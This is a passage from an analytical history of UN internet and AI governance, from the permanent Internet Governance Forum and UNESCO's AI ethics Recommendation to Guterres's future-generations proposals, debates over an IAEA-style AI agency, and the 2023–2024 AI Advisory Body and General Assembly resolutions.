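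States agreed in Tunis to create the Forum, which satisfied the supporters of the multistakeholder model. They also promised "enhanced cooperation", through which governments would carry out their responsibilities for international internet policy on an equal footing. They have never agreed on what the phrase requires. Some developing countries understood it as a promise of a new intergovernmental body, while the United States and its allies thought existing organisations could fulfil it by working together better. A UN working group asked to recommend how to put enhanced cooperation into practice finished in 2018 without a consensus. By then the original grievance had been partly resolved, because the United States had given up its contract with ICANN in 2016.

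Russia, China, Cuba and some other developing countries have argued for more intergovernmental control. They say that making public policy is the job of governments and that a foreign company has no standing to help set a country's rules. Multistakeholder meetings may be open to everybody, but the people who can afford to attend them regularly usually work for large companies, rich governments or well-funded Western organisations. In the General Assembly, Chad at least has the same vote as the United States.

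The European Union, the United States, Japan and most technical organisations have defended the multistakeholder model. Private companies own most of the networks, and volunteers and non-profits maintain many of the standards, so governments negotiating alone could easily agree on something unworkable. Defenders also suspect that some governments want international approval for censorship and surveillance at home, which is harder to arrange quietly when journalists and human rights groups take part.

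The multistakeholder and intergovernmental sides both have a point, and they differ less than their labels suggest. European governments praise the multistakeholder model at the UN but pass binding digital laws at home without giving companies a vote. Chinese companies and researchers take part in the Forum, and one of the Leadership Panel's first members, Xue Lan, is a Chinese academic. It seems reasonable for companies to be heard and for governments to decide, if those governments answer to their citizens. Many do not, which is the hardest problem for the intergovernmental side. The multistakeholder side has a similar problem with AI, because a handful of companies know far more than the other participants and stand to lose money from strict rules.

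### The Forum becomes permanent

States first gave the Forum a five-year mandate, then renewed it for another five years and then for ten, so it was due to expire in 2025. They considered its future at the twenty-year review of the World Summit, which ended in New York on 17 December 2025. The UN General Assembly decided in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) that the Forum "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations". Its secretariat stays in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

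The Assembly wanted the Forum to have "appropriate staffing and resources" but left the amount to the UN's usual budget procedures. It invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the session that ran to September 2026. Because the UN is cutting its budget, the permanent Forum may still be short of staff. The Assembly also welcomed the Leadership Panel and the more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that have formed around the main one.

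The Assembly gave something to both sides of the old dispute. It declared that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", with each group taking part according to its role. It also reaffirmed the Tunis promise of enhanced cooperation and asked the Forum to set up a dialogue among governments, with other stakeholders participating. That request was probably a concession to states that find the Forum too informal.

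According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, the text passed by consensus despite reservations from several delegations, and states will hold the next high-level review in 2035. Digital Watch's *Morning session* reports that many speakers praised the Forum and welcomed its permanent mandate. The RCC, a regional body for communications administrations from Russia and other former Soviet states, also listed the permanent mandate among the results, but it described the outcome as favouring a "multilateral approach" to internet governance. That reading is strained because the text's central paragraph uses the term "multi-stakeholder", although the reference to enhanced cooperation gives it some support.

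The review only touched on AI. The Assembly noted ongoing work on a scientific panel, welcomed a new global dialogue on AI governance, and asked UN agencies to map their existing AI training for developing countries and fill the gaps. According to the ITU, it also asked for a joint plan in 2026 to keep work on the summit's goals from duplicating work on the Global Digital Compact, a separate 2024 agreement among states on digital policy.

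### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

In November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked for a global standard on the ethics of AI. A group of 24 experts wrote a first draft in 2020, government representatives negotiated the text in 2021, and the General Conference adopted it in November of that year.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls the Recommendation the first multilateral agreement on AI ethics and counts 194 states as committed to it. That commitment is not legally binding, because UNESCO adopted the text as a recommendation rather than a convention, which would bind the states that ratified it. UNESCO's constitution requires members to put a recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and report on what they have done about it, but they can meet these obligations without carrying it out. The figure of 194 must also date from after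 the adoption in November 2021, because the United States was outside UNESCO at the time and took no part.

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. It derives ten principles from them, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and advises governments in eleven policy areas, from data and health to gender and employment. Under its more definite provisions, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and governments should not give such systems legal personality. China and Russia also adopted these provisions, which shows how much a state will accept when a text has no enforcement. Their adoption also gives domestic critics an official standard to quote.

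UNESCO's main tool for turning its AI ethics standard into policy is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, economy, education, research and infrastructure. UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, together with an ethical impact assessment for judging individual AI projects. Governments volunteer for the readiness assessment, which produces a report with recommendations. It does not rank countries or certify any AI system as safe.

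Chile was the first country to finish UNESCO's AI readiness assessment. A consulting firm hired by UNESCO did the work with a Chilean ministry in less than a year, when about 50 countries were using the method, according to Indice Latam. In 2024 the Chilean government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, though it might well have done both without the assessment. India published its assessment in February 2026 after consulting more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). Kazakhstan began its own that May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

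By 2025 UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, according to the ITU report. That number includes countries still in the middle of an assessment. The list includes few of the places where companies develop the most powerful models. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs a separate AI assessment. By July 2026 it had finished 26 and had ten more in progress, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). The two agencies ask partly different questions, but a small ministry could reasonably wonder why the UN needs both surveys, six years after Guterres complained that AI initiatives lacked coordination.

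The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, returned in July 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. The State Department objected to what it called UNESCO's divisive social and cultural causes and to its admission of Palestine as a member. The Recommendation remains in place for the other member states. UNESCO will lose about 8 per cent of its budget, which could slow the assessments, although outside donors such as Japan and the European Commission have paid for many of them. The United States will no longer have a vote on revisions or a duty to report. American companies can still follow the Recommendation, as Microsoft and Salesforce pledged to do in 2024, but UNESCO cannot compel them to, whether or not the United States is a member.

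## Our Common Agenda and its proposals on future generations and global risk, 2021 to 2023

In September 2020, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, UN member states marked the organization's 75th anniversary with a declaration asking Guterres to report within a year on how to meet current and future challenges. The resulting UN report, *Our Common Agenda* (2021), revived the proposal for an envoy for future generations, which Ban Ki-moon had listed among his options in 2013, and proposed several new institutions. Guterres himself had requested the earlier advice from the Panel on Digital Cooperation, but governments had requested this report, so they could hardly let its proposals lapse without a discussion.

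The consultation behind the report included an anniversary survey answered by more than 1.5 million people and a later online exercise that collected over 520 proposals from participants in 147 countries. Guterres's sources, listed in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda References*, include a 2021 paper on representing future generations from the UN Foundation, a charity that helped to run the consultation. When he presented the report on 10 September 2021, he warned of "serious instability and climate chaos", according to the United Nations (2021). Most of the report concerns urgent matters such as vaccines, the climate and social protection, and about three of its 60 pages cover future generations.

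Guterres argued there that states had recognised future people for decades without changing how they made decisions. Demographers expected 10.9 billion people to be born by the end of the century, mostly in Africa and Asia. IISD's *Secretary-General Unveils Vision for Future-Oriented UN* quotes his complaint that they and today's young people were "barely represented" in global decisions. Governments could now model the climate and population as far as 2100, but volatile markets and politics still rewarded quick results. He wanted the UN to study the long term more seriously and create bodies to defend future people's interests. These proposals address only part of the problem, because ministers who ignore good forecasts are often responding to voters who want the money spent now. Neither better forecasts nor a UN official will change what those voters want.

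Guterres could start some of this work with his own staff. For the rest, he proposed a Summit of the Future, where heads of government would negotiate on seven subjects: global public goods, sustainable development after 2030, peace, digital technology, outer space, major risks and future generations. He suggested September 2023, but states chose September 2024. Negotiating so many subjects together lets governments trade concessions on one for concessions on another. A country with no interest in future generations may accept a text about them in return for something on development, or it may refuse to agree unless that text is removed.

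Guterres explained his ideas in more detail in a series of policy briefs. Aydoğan, Bonaccorsi and Schmidt (2023) counted eleven briefs planned for March to July 2023, starting with one on future generations.

### The envoy and the declaration

In 2021 Guterres wanted a Special Envoy for Future Generations to represent people who would be born over the coming century. The envoy would also help the UN plan for the long term and explore with governments whether a more permanent body should speak for future people. In the first brief, the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), he wrote that he intended to appoint the envoy, but he had not done so by December 2026.

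According to the brief, the envoy would speak for future people in UN meetings, advise on the likely long-term effects of proposed policies, help governments that asked for it, and connect national offices such as the Welsh commissioner's. She might report to the General Assembly every year, but she would run no programmes. The role is close to that of the envoy in Ban's 2013 report. It has much less power than the Israeli commissioner had, since the envoy could not demand information or delay a decision.

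Appointing an envoy was one of the easier proposals to carry out, because a Secretary-General can do it without a resolution. It was also easy to neglect, because nothing obliged Guterres to act and a successor could drop the post. He asked states to endorse the appointment in their Declaration on Future Generations. An endorsement would have given the envoy more authority and probably a better claim to funding, but asking for one also gave opponents a chance to remove it from the text.

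The Declaration would build on UNESCO's 1997 text. In 2021 Guterres wanted it to specify what people alive now owe to later generations and to include a way to monitor how governments deal with long-term problems. The 2023 brief lists 16 possible elements. States would define future generations as people not yet born, as distinct from today's young people. They would recognise a duty to protect future generations from foreseeable harm, commit to humanity's continued existence, and take future people into account in national and international decisions. They would also agree to check later whether these commitments had made a difference.

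Like other Assembly declarations, the Declaration would not be binding. By January 2023 at least 394 Assembly resolutions had mentioned future generations, the first in 1961. Guterres acknowledged the danger that the Declaration would merely add to them. Without a permanent forum to follow it up, he wrote, states risked more "strong rhetoric not backed by any practical means of implementation".

### From the Trusteeship Council to a new commission

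Guterres first proposed the Trusteeship Council for that forum, as Guido de Marco had in 1991. The Council had suspended its work in 1994, after the last territory it supervised left the trusteeship system. In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres invited states to reopen it so that governments and others could deliberate there on behalf of future generations. It would advise on the global commons (areas such as the high seas and the atmosphere, which no state owns), global public goods and long-term risks.

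Repurposing the Trusteeship Council to represent future generations was attractive because the Charter makes it a principal organ of the UN, alongside the General Assembly and the Security Council. But its membership is tied to the trust territories it was created to oversee. None remain, so its only members are the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are unrepresentative of future generations, most of whom will be born in Africa and Asia. Changing the membership would require a Charter amendment. Several delegations expressed reservations, and by March 2023 Guterres had dropped the idea, writing in a United Nations brief that it "did not find favour among Member States".

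Guterres recommended a commission on future generations instead, which the Assembly could create by an ordinary resolution. Its members would discuss how to apply the Declaration, hear the envoy's assessments and compare what different countries had tried, but they would make no decisions. Companies, civil society and young people would also take part. Guterres mentioned weaker arrangements too, such as an informal meeting or a recurring item on the agenda of an existing body. Ban had also included a recurring item among his four options, but states had not taken it up.

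### The Futures Laboratory and the risk report

The Futures Laboratory, or Futures Lab, was Guterres's name for a set of tasks more than an institution: assessing the future effects of the UN's own major policies, bringing together forecasters from different agencies, reporting on catastrophic risks, and training governments that wanted to plan further ahead. By 2023 he was calling it a network, which he could assemble cheaply from existing staff. Agencies would not need the Lab's approval to adopt a policy, so they could go ahead with a programme even if an assessment showed that it would harm people in 2080.

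The Lab would also contribute to a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, which Guterres wanted to present to member states every five years. Outside experts would help write it, and it would draw on existing exercises such as the International Monetary Fund's annual search for early signs of financial trouble. Five years is a long time for some of the risks he had in mind. If the first edition had come out in September 2021, 14 months before the release of ChatGPT, the second would not have appeared until 2026.

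*Our Common Agenda* discusses the worst risks more directly than UN documents usually do. Guterres wrote that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction, and that new technology, climate change and diseases passed from animals had since made other extreme risks possible. He wanted clearer definitions of catastrophic and existential risks but thought the UN should prepare without waiting for them, because preparation costs far less than disaster. His examples included another pandemic, a biological attack, a nuclear event and "technological or scientific developments gone awry".

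That list does not name AI. The chapter on digital technology does discuss it, and there Guterres suggested that a Global Digital Compact could promote regulation to keep AI in line with shared values. He separately asked for limits on autonomous weapons. In 2021 he treated AI mainly as a digital policy issue and existential risk as an issue of preparing for emergencies. His briefs first connected the two in 2023, and only in passing.

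### The Emergency Platform

Guterres proposed the Emergency Platform because the UN had coordinated the response to COVID-19 poorly. The World Health Organization could advise on the disease, but the pandemic also closed schools, broke supply chains and pushed poor countries into debt, and no single agency was responsible for all of these problems. In the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), he defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's population and spreads from one sector to others. He counted two so far this century, the pandemic and the 2022 surge in food and energy prices.

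The Platform would be a set of procedures, agreed in advance, that the Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to use. It would have no permanent office or staff. In a crisis he would first consult the President of the Assembly, the affected countries, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the President of the Security Council. He would consider how severe, widespread and complicated the shock was, and whether an existing body could handle it. If he activated the Platform, agencies would lend staff from a list prepared beforehand. Governments, development banks, companies and charities would meet and make specific promises of money, expertise or policy changes. The Platform would close after a set period unless he extended it, and he would report regularly to the Assembly.

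In 2021 Guterres wrote that a sufficiently large crisis would trigger the Platform automatically. The 2023 brief still uses the word "automatically", but it lets the Secretary-General decide and sets no threshold for deaths or economic losses. Omitting a threshold is partly sensible, because nobody can write a precise trigger for an unknown disaster. But it leaves much to the judgement of one official, who could also prolong the arrangement without asking the Assembly. To reassure governments, Guterres promised full respect for their sovereignty and said that each state would keep the main responsibility for people on its territory.

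The Secretary-General had already done something similar without standing authority when he set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance in April 2022. Six heads of state and government served as its champions, and the Assembly welcomed it the next month. He argued that he still needed the new power because arrangements made in advance would be faster and more predictable, and because agencies would have to cooperate with him and report to him. But the agencies would also remain accountable to their own governing bodies, and the brief does not resolve what happens if the International Monetary Fund's board disagrees with him. The Platform also could not have forced rich countries to share their vaccines, and their failure to do so was probably the worst of the pandemic response.

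The brief lists seven kinds of possible shock, including the release of a biological agent, a large disruption in cyberspace and a major accident in outer space. None of the entries mentions AI, although an AI-assisted cyberattack would fit the cyberspace entry, and the seventh entry covers anything unforeseen.

States liked the idea at first, according to Guterres. They asked who would belong to the Platform, who would pay and what would activate it, and they wanted to avoid duplicating existing bodies. He proposed to cover the initial costs from existing resources, which means taking staff and money from other work. The Quaker UN Office (2023) told a UN consultation that month that the brief left out how the response to a shock could also help to build peace.

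### AI in the Global Digital Compact

AI was much more prominent in the United Nations brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), dated 25 April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's release. Guterres complained that a company could bring a chatbot to market more easily than a soft toy. Firms were releasing systems before anyone could explain their outputs or had properly assessed the consequences, and he did not think industry should be left to regulate itself.

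He asked states to start a joint research effort with industry to make AI systems safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. He also suggested they consider requiring a minimum share of all AI investment to go to governance and alignment, but did not say how large a share. A high-level advisory body, with members from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society, would meet regularly to compare national and industry rules and recommend ways to make them compatible. He added that some uses of AI might be so hard to reconcile with human rights law that states should ban them.

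In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism to identify the global problems that most needed better governance. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, led the Board. Its April 2023 report proposed a fund to encourage research on, and preparation for, existential risks from ungoverned AI. In the brief, Guterres asked states to consider the fund but gave no amount and named no donor. The Board also called for a global commission on "just and sustainable digitalization" and an agreement on the use of data by 2030.

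Guterres suggested an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the Compact, where governments, companies and civil society would review progress without negotiating a text. The Internet Governance Forum already met every year with similar participants and did not negotiate texts either. Guterres said the new forum would be a hub connecting existing forums, and that the Internet Governance Forum would keep its work on the internet. His annex lists dozens of UN bodies and conferences on digital subjects, and the new forum would have added another meeting for small countries that could not send people to all of them.

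### Designs from Oxford

Some of the most detailed work on the Declaration came from outside the UN. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) proposed a short text modelled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has 30 articles and fewer than 1,800 words. Thomas Hale, Finlay Moorhouse and a third author, the philosopher Toby Ord, all worked at Oxford, and Ord had written a book on existential risk. Guterres cited an earlier version of the paper in his brief on future generations.

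They feared that every delegation would add its favourite cause until the Declaration meant nothing. They therefore wanted to include only issues that remain within human control and on which present choices have large effects that last far into the future. They chose four themes: a sustainable planet, responsible management of emerging technology, existential risk, and long-term development. Under technology, they singled out advanced AI and synthetic biology. Guterres's list of elements refers to existential threats and the "safe development of technology" but does not name AI or synthetic biology.

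Hale and colleagues argued for an international response to existential risk partly on economic grounds. Protection against such a risk benefits every country, but the country that pays for it receives only a fraction of the benefit. A state with 1 per cent of the world's people, for example, might get roughly 1 per cent of the gain from preventing a catastrophe, so it would spend far less than would be best for the world as a whole. Future people would get most of the benefit but can't help pay for it.

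They also warned that small risks accumulate. A government can easily ignore a disaster with a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year during one term in office, but over a century the chance comes to about 18 per cent. Nobody can measure the annual chance of an AI catastrophe as an insurer measures the chance of a car crash, and they conceded that warnings about technologies still in development are speculative. They answered that a reasonable person wears a seat belt on every journey. The comparison supports cheap precautions better than expensive ones, and it is little help in deciding which precautions to take.

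They wanted to go further than Guterres on institutions, and thought an envoy would be less effective than an independent High Commissioner for Future Generations with a substantial office. The High Commissioner would review important UN decisions and report publicly where these neglected future people. Campaigners had proposed this task in 2012, but Ban had left it out. The UN has only two comparable posts, for human rights and for refugees, and states took 46 years to create the one for human rights.

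By April 2024, five months before the summit, part of the Oxford group was building on Guterres's proposal for an envoy. In *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations*, Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva (2024) explained how a forum could give the envoy an audience, while the envoy gave the forum something definite to discuss at each meeting. The envoy would collect examples from national institutions, regularly publish a review of how well governments were carrying out the Declaration, and bring the results to the forum. Governments would use the forum to describe their own progress, question experts and perhaps send recommendations to the Assembly.

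The envoy would still review UN decisions, but now "in collaboration with other UN organs", which might soften her criticism. Civil society organisations consulted on the Declaration saw value in appointing her before the summit. The paper asked governments to welcome the appointment, and called on governments and philanthropic organisations to fund her work properly. It left open whether the forum should be a new council, a subsidiary of the Assembly, an informal group or an extension of the forum on sustainable development. It also kept the Trusteeship Council as an option, a year after Guterres had given up on it.

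### Present poverty and future people

States discussed *Our Common Agenda* in more than 25 General Assembly meetings. From June to September 2022, Fiji and the Netherlands led consultations on the proposed Declaration on Future Generations and wrote a paper on what it might contain. Jamaica later replaced Fiji, according to the Stimson Center's *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (2023). Delegations asked for a definition of future generations and an explanation of how governments should balance duties to them against duties to people alive now.

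Developing countries feared that proposals for future generations would divert money and attention from their own citizens. The UN estimated in 2021 that the pandemic had pushed another 124 million people into extreme poverty, and governments were far behind on the development goals they had set for 2030. A small mission in New York may have only a few diplomats, so work on a commission for future generations leaves them less time for talks on debt or climate finance.

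Guterres replied in the United Nations brief that there was "no trade-off" between present and future needs. He wrote that the first thing to do for future people was to keep the promises already made to people alive now. Most people born later this century will be born in countries that are now poor or middle-income, so schools and clinics built there today will help them too. He added that the world would be closer to the 2030 goals if governments had done more beforehand about climate change and pandemics. SOIF, a non-profit that promotes long-term planning, likewise argued that justice today and fairness to later generations go together, and that national reforms would stay fragile until politicians made that case.

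According to Hale and colleagues, before 2020 the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing the next pandemic, and the whole world probably spent not much more than twice that. Projections of the economic cost of COVID-19 exceed $50 trillion, perhaps 250 times what the world had spent on preparation over the previous decade. More spending might not have stopped the virus, but it would have paid for itself even if it had reduced the damage by only a few per cent, and the people it helped would have included many of the world's poorest.

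The reply is convincing for pandemics, girls' education and early warning of storms, where the same money helps people now and later. But "no trade-off" is too strong as a general rule. Suppose a poor country finds a large gas field. The revenue could pay for hospitals within a few years, while the emissions would add to the warming its grandchildren live with. Leaving the gas in the ground might be right, but the country would lose that revenue, and its government would have good reason to ask richer states to pay for the alternative. Guterres called for more climate finance and for reform of international lending, but his proposals on future generations came with no money for either.

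## The proposed world AI agency and the AI Advisory Body, 2023 to 2024

In the spring of 2023, while Guterres was asking governments for an advisory body on AI, people outside the UN began to ask for something much stronger. In April, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called in *The Economist* for an international AI agency. On 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, made a more specific proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass human abilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons.

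The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test them against safety standards and restrict how widely a company released them. Companies would adopt some of these rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then require them. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Altman and his colleagues thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would probably have had no power over anything OpenAI was selling at the time.

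The idea of a world AI agency predates ChatGPT. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an International AI Organization that would begin as a forum for governments to discuss policy and would later take on regulation. It argued that binding powers would suit the problem better, but that governments would not agree to them until they knew what the organisation was for and who would belong to it.

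Guterres backed the proposal on 12 June 2023, saying he would favour an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). In July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he also mentioned the UN's civil aviation agency and its climate science panel as possible models. Creating an agency was up to governments, so he promised to appoint advisers to study the options.

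### Inspections on the nuclear model

The IAEA dates from 1957. A state that signs a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors visit to check the declaration. If they find a problem, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can refer it to the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out. States accept inspection partly because they get something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology.

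Nuclear inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, and enriching it requires a large plant. But a trained AI model is a file that somebody can copy onto a few drives, and there is no unit for measuring how dangerous it is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the material the IAEA verifies, so an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would lack the knowledge that makes the IAEA effective.

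Supporters reply that developers still need enormous physical resources to train the most advanced models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a detailed defence of the agency, estimates that if trends continue, the training runs of 2030 will be 10,000 times larger than the one for GPT-4. They would use five gigawatts of power and the equivalent of tens of millions of the leading AI chips of 2023. An agency could audit the data centres and send cryptographic puzzles to chips at random. A late answer might mean that the chip was busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, so the company could keep its methods secret.

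Watching for very large training runs is probably the best option available to an agency. It could catch the first developer to build a dangerous model, but it would miss most of the later ones because they could use much less computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight.

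Governments would also have to let the inspectors in. Even the IAEA gets its broader rights of access from an Additional Protocol that states can refuse. North Korea joined the agency in 1974 and left in 1994, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*, and it has since tested nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would visit data centres that hold commercial secrets and perhaps military ones, and a government might reasonably fear that an inspector would pass them to a rival.

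It is less clear what an AI agency could offer in return. Inspectors can check that a country uses its reactor for electricity, but the same general-purpose model that helps chemists find medicines may also help them find poisons. Rewarding cooperative states with access to the most capable models could therefore spread the abilities the agency was meant to control.

Some critics, including Watson in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, reject the nuclear model altogether. The 2025 defence answers that most assessments credit the IAEA with building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations. The record supports a moderate version of this claim. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, although the treaty and military alliances deserve much of the credit.

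*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, lists another common criticism. Governments built the nuclear regime after Hiroshima showed them the danger, and they have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI. Defenders of the analogy reply that the main powers already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply better evidence. I expect that agreement to both help and hinder international inspection, since a government that treats AI as a matter of national security may want inspectors in its rival's data centres but not in its own.

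An agency could start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The 2025 defence proposes a similar progression for AI. National AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would first agree on methods, governments would then turn these into common standards, and inspectors would try out visits to data centres last. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also reports a 2025 proposal by Robinson for the UN to convene an agency by 2028, starting with talks between the United States and China.

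### Standards, science and a shared laboratory

Ho and colleagues, who included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compared the inspecting agency with several gentler models. One was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards and audits how well national authorities apply them. If a country falls short, others may refuse to let its aircraft land, so most governments have a commercial reason to comply. Similarly, states could refuse to import AI systems from countries whose regulation had failed an international audit.

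The threat would be weaker for AI, because an airline needs permission to land, while people can download a model or use it through a website. Aviation is a mature technology, and regulators can usually tell a civilian aircraft from a military one. AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate standards, and Ho and colleagues noted that the most advanced models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how aviation and shipping combine standards, audits and accident investigations, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

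At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess published research and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The panel has no inspectors and conducts no audits. Its method depends on a large body of science. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023 there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and experts disagreed about whether it could cause human extinction. Ho and colleagues feared that governments would politicise an AI panel more easily, because its members would have no well-established discipline to protect them. A full IPCC assessment also takes more than five years, during which several generations of AI models can appear.

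CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools its members' money to build machines that few of them could afford alone. An equivalent for AI safety would have its own computing power and recruit leading researchers from around the world. It would also need access to companies' best models, which the companies would be reluctant to give because visitors might steal or copy them. Researchers can design safety tests with the access that paying customers have, but they need the model itself to study how it works internally. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the riskiest systems.

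These models depend on each other to some extent. Inspectors cannot enforce a standard that has not been written, and governments are unlikely to agree on one while their scientists disagree about the danger. This is a good reason to start with the science, provided that AI develops slowly enough to leave time for standards and inspections.

### The AI Advisory Body

Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, and the UN had received more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* web page. The chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, the Chinese researchers Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, and Abeba Birhane, a prominent critic of bias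 in AI. Gill, the technology envoy, was also a member, and his office ran the secretariat with donor money.

The members all served in a personal capacity, but some worked for AI companies and were helping to decide whether the UN should propose inspecting those companies. That is a fair concern, although OpenAI had publicly asked for inspections. The terms of reference invited the Body to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timing of a new international agency, so the members could have proposed one.

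The Body met in New York, Geneva and Singapore, held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, and received over 250 written submissions. It listed 47 other consultations and briefings in 2024, 15 of them under Europe and two under Africa. Many of the rest were global or online, but the imbalance is awkward because the Body went on to criticise others for leaving Africa out.

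Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared on 21 December 2023. Members had decided that "form follows function", so they described the work that international institutions should do before choosing the institutions. They ranked seven functions from the softest to the hardest:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it may do.
2. Make national rules compatible, through a framework that states would endorse at the UN.
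3. Develop common standards for safety and risk management.
4. Help people develop and use AI, for example through liability rules and testing across borders.
5. Share data, computing power and expertise.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold states and companies to agreed norms, some of them possibly binding.

The Advisory Body thought scientific assessments could start within six to twelve months, while negotiating new norms would take two to three years. It expected verification, enforcement and an emergency capacity that included "off-switches" to each take more than three years.

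Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* said the UN could build new institutions, rely on existing ones, write model rules for states to copy, or act as "a kind of global scold". The Advisory Body's interim report left most of these possibilities open. In the consultations that followed, some organisations asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". Others replied that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for enforcement.

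### The American and Chinese resolutions

While the Body was consulting, the General Assembly adopted its first two general resolutions on AI. The United States led the negotiations on the first, resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. More than 120 states sponsored it, including China, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law, and encourages developers to test systems for risks before release. It also asks richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.

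China led the second resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote, with more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. It is mainly about access, and calls for more help with skills, infrastructure and research in developing countries, with the UN playing a central part in organising that help. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China could quote that language against American restrictions on advanced chip exports, although the resolution does not mention them.

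The American and Chinese resolutions overlap a great deal, and both leave out military uses. The American one gives more space to safe design and human rights, and the Chinese one to development and technology sharing. Each government could support the other's resolution because neither text required it to change its policy. Neither resolution set up an AI agency or a fund. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, described the resolutions as a sign that the leading AI countries saw a need to include more states.

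### The evidence in the final report

The Body looked at seven initiatives outside the UN to show how many states had no part in existing arrangements. These were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant document or, for the convention, joined the drafting; belonging to the European Union or African Union was not enough.

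Of the UN's 193 members, 118 were party to none of the seven.

| UN regional group | Members | Party to none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Only the G7 members were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have been, because the G7 statement was open only to members. The count also left out regional agreements and UNESCO's Recommendation, which nearly every state had accepted. It measures signatures rather than influence, and a small country that signed the Seoul declaration may have had little say in its wording. The figure of 118 is still good evidence that most developing countries were absent from the main forums outside the UN.

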